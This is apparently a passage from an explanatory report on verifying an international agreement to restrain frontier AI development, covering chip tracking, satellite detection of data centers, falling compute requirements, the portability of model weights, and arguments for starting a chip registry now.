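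Engineers are working on ways for inspectors to check compliance while seeing less. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method of recording the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips, even if the two sides do not trust each other's processors. The record would give inspectors raw evidence of how a company used its chips, but someone would still have to decide whether the work was allowed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that most of the hardware methods best suited to a treaty still need research or are speculative, and that those available now would be of limited use for one. An agreement in the next year or two would therefore have to rely on inspectors visiting buildings in person.

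Finding undeclared chips is the hardest part. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the buildings for only 15% of the total. It searched only for large sites and used public information, so governments could do better. Still, hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner. If 1% of all the chips stayed hidden, that would be about 200,000.

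Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably spot a data center that uses more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Satellites might miss smaller data centers, and a country could spread its training over many small sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests relying more on whistleblowers and on records of each chip's movements, which would still work if the sites were small.

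Training a frontier model currently takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, according to Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*. The number needed for a given level of ability falls as researchers find better methods, and estimates of the fall in computing power range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, and the chips and the training time stay the same:

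| Computing power needed falls by | Time until 10,000 chips are enough | Time until 100 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| **3 times a year** | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| **60 times a year** | 7 months | 20 months |

A limit on chips alone would thus protect the world for months to a few years before small hidden sites became a serious problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, uses the slower rate but says progress is sometimes much faster. Peter Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would also have to restrict some research. Inspectors could interview the fairly few people who can advance the field, though this would stop working once AI could do the research itself. AI Impacts is more hopeful that progress would slow, because money and talented people would leave a field that could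 no longer train large models.

Once someone has trained a dangerous model, an agreement becomes much harder to enforce. The files for the largest openly published models total about a terabyte each, which fits on a portable drive. A country that deleted its copy could not prove it had kept no others, and if a company publishes the files, nobody can recall them. A model that took 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, so inspectors would have to find far smaller sites.

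*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that restraint between the United States and China can last as long as each could still respond in time to a secret advance by the other. An agreement therefore would not have to catch every violation. A country could safely accept imperfect inspections if it expected to discover cheating with a year to spare, but not if it expected only a week's notice. If both kept building chips during a pause, a cheater could use them to advance faster, leaving the other side less time to respond.

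Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors an international halt, sorts the possible obstacles by how easily governments could undo them. He thinks progress in training methods and the release of a dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse, and that chips would be hard to track once they had spread widely. He thinks governments could reverse a refusal to accept inspections or excessive influence by AI companies. He therefore wants governments to start tracking chips now, even if they have not decided whether to restrain AI.

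By his argument, the belief that nobody can control AI could make itself true even without a race between countries. Officials who hold it have no reason to pay for a chip registry. Chips then spread to places that inspectors can't find, and within a few years nobody can control AI. The belief would be the cause only if the officials would otherwise have set up the registry. They might also decide against one because companies object or because they don't think AI is dangerous.
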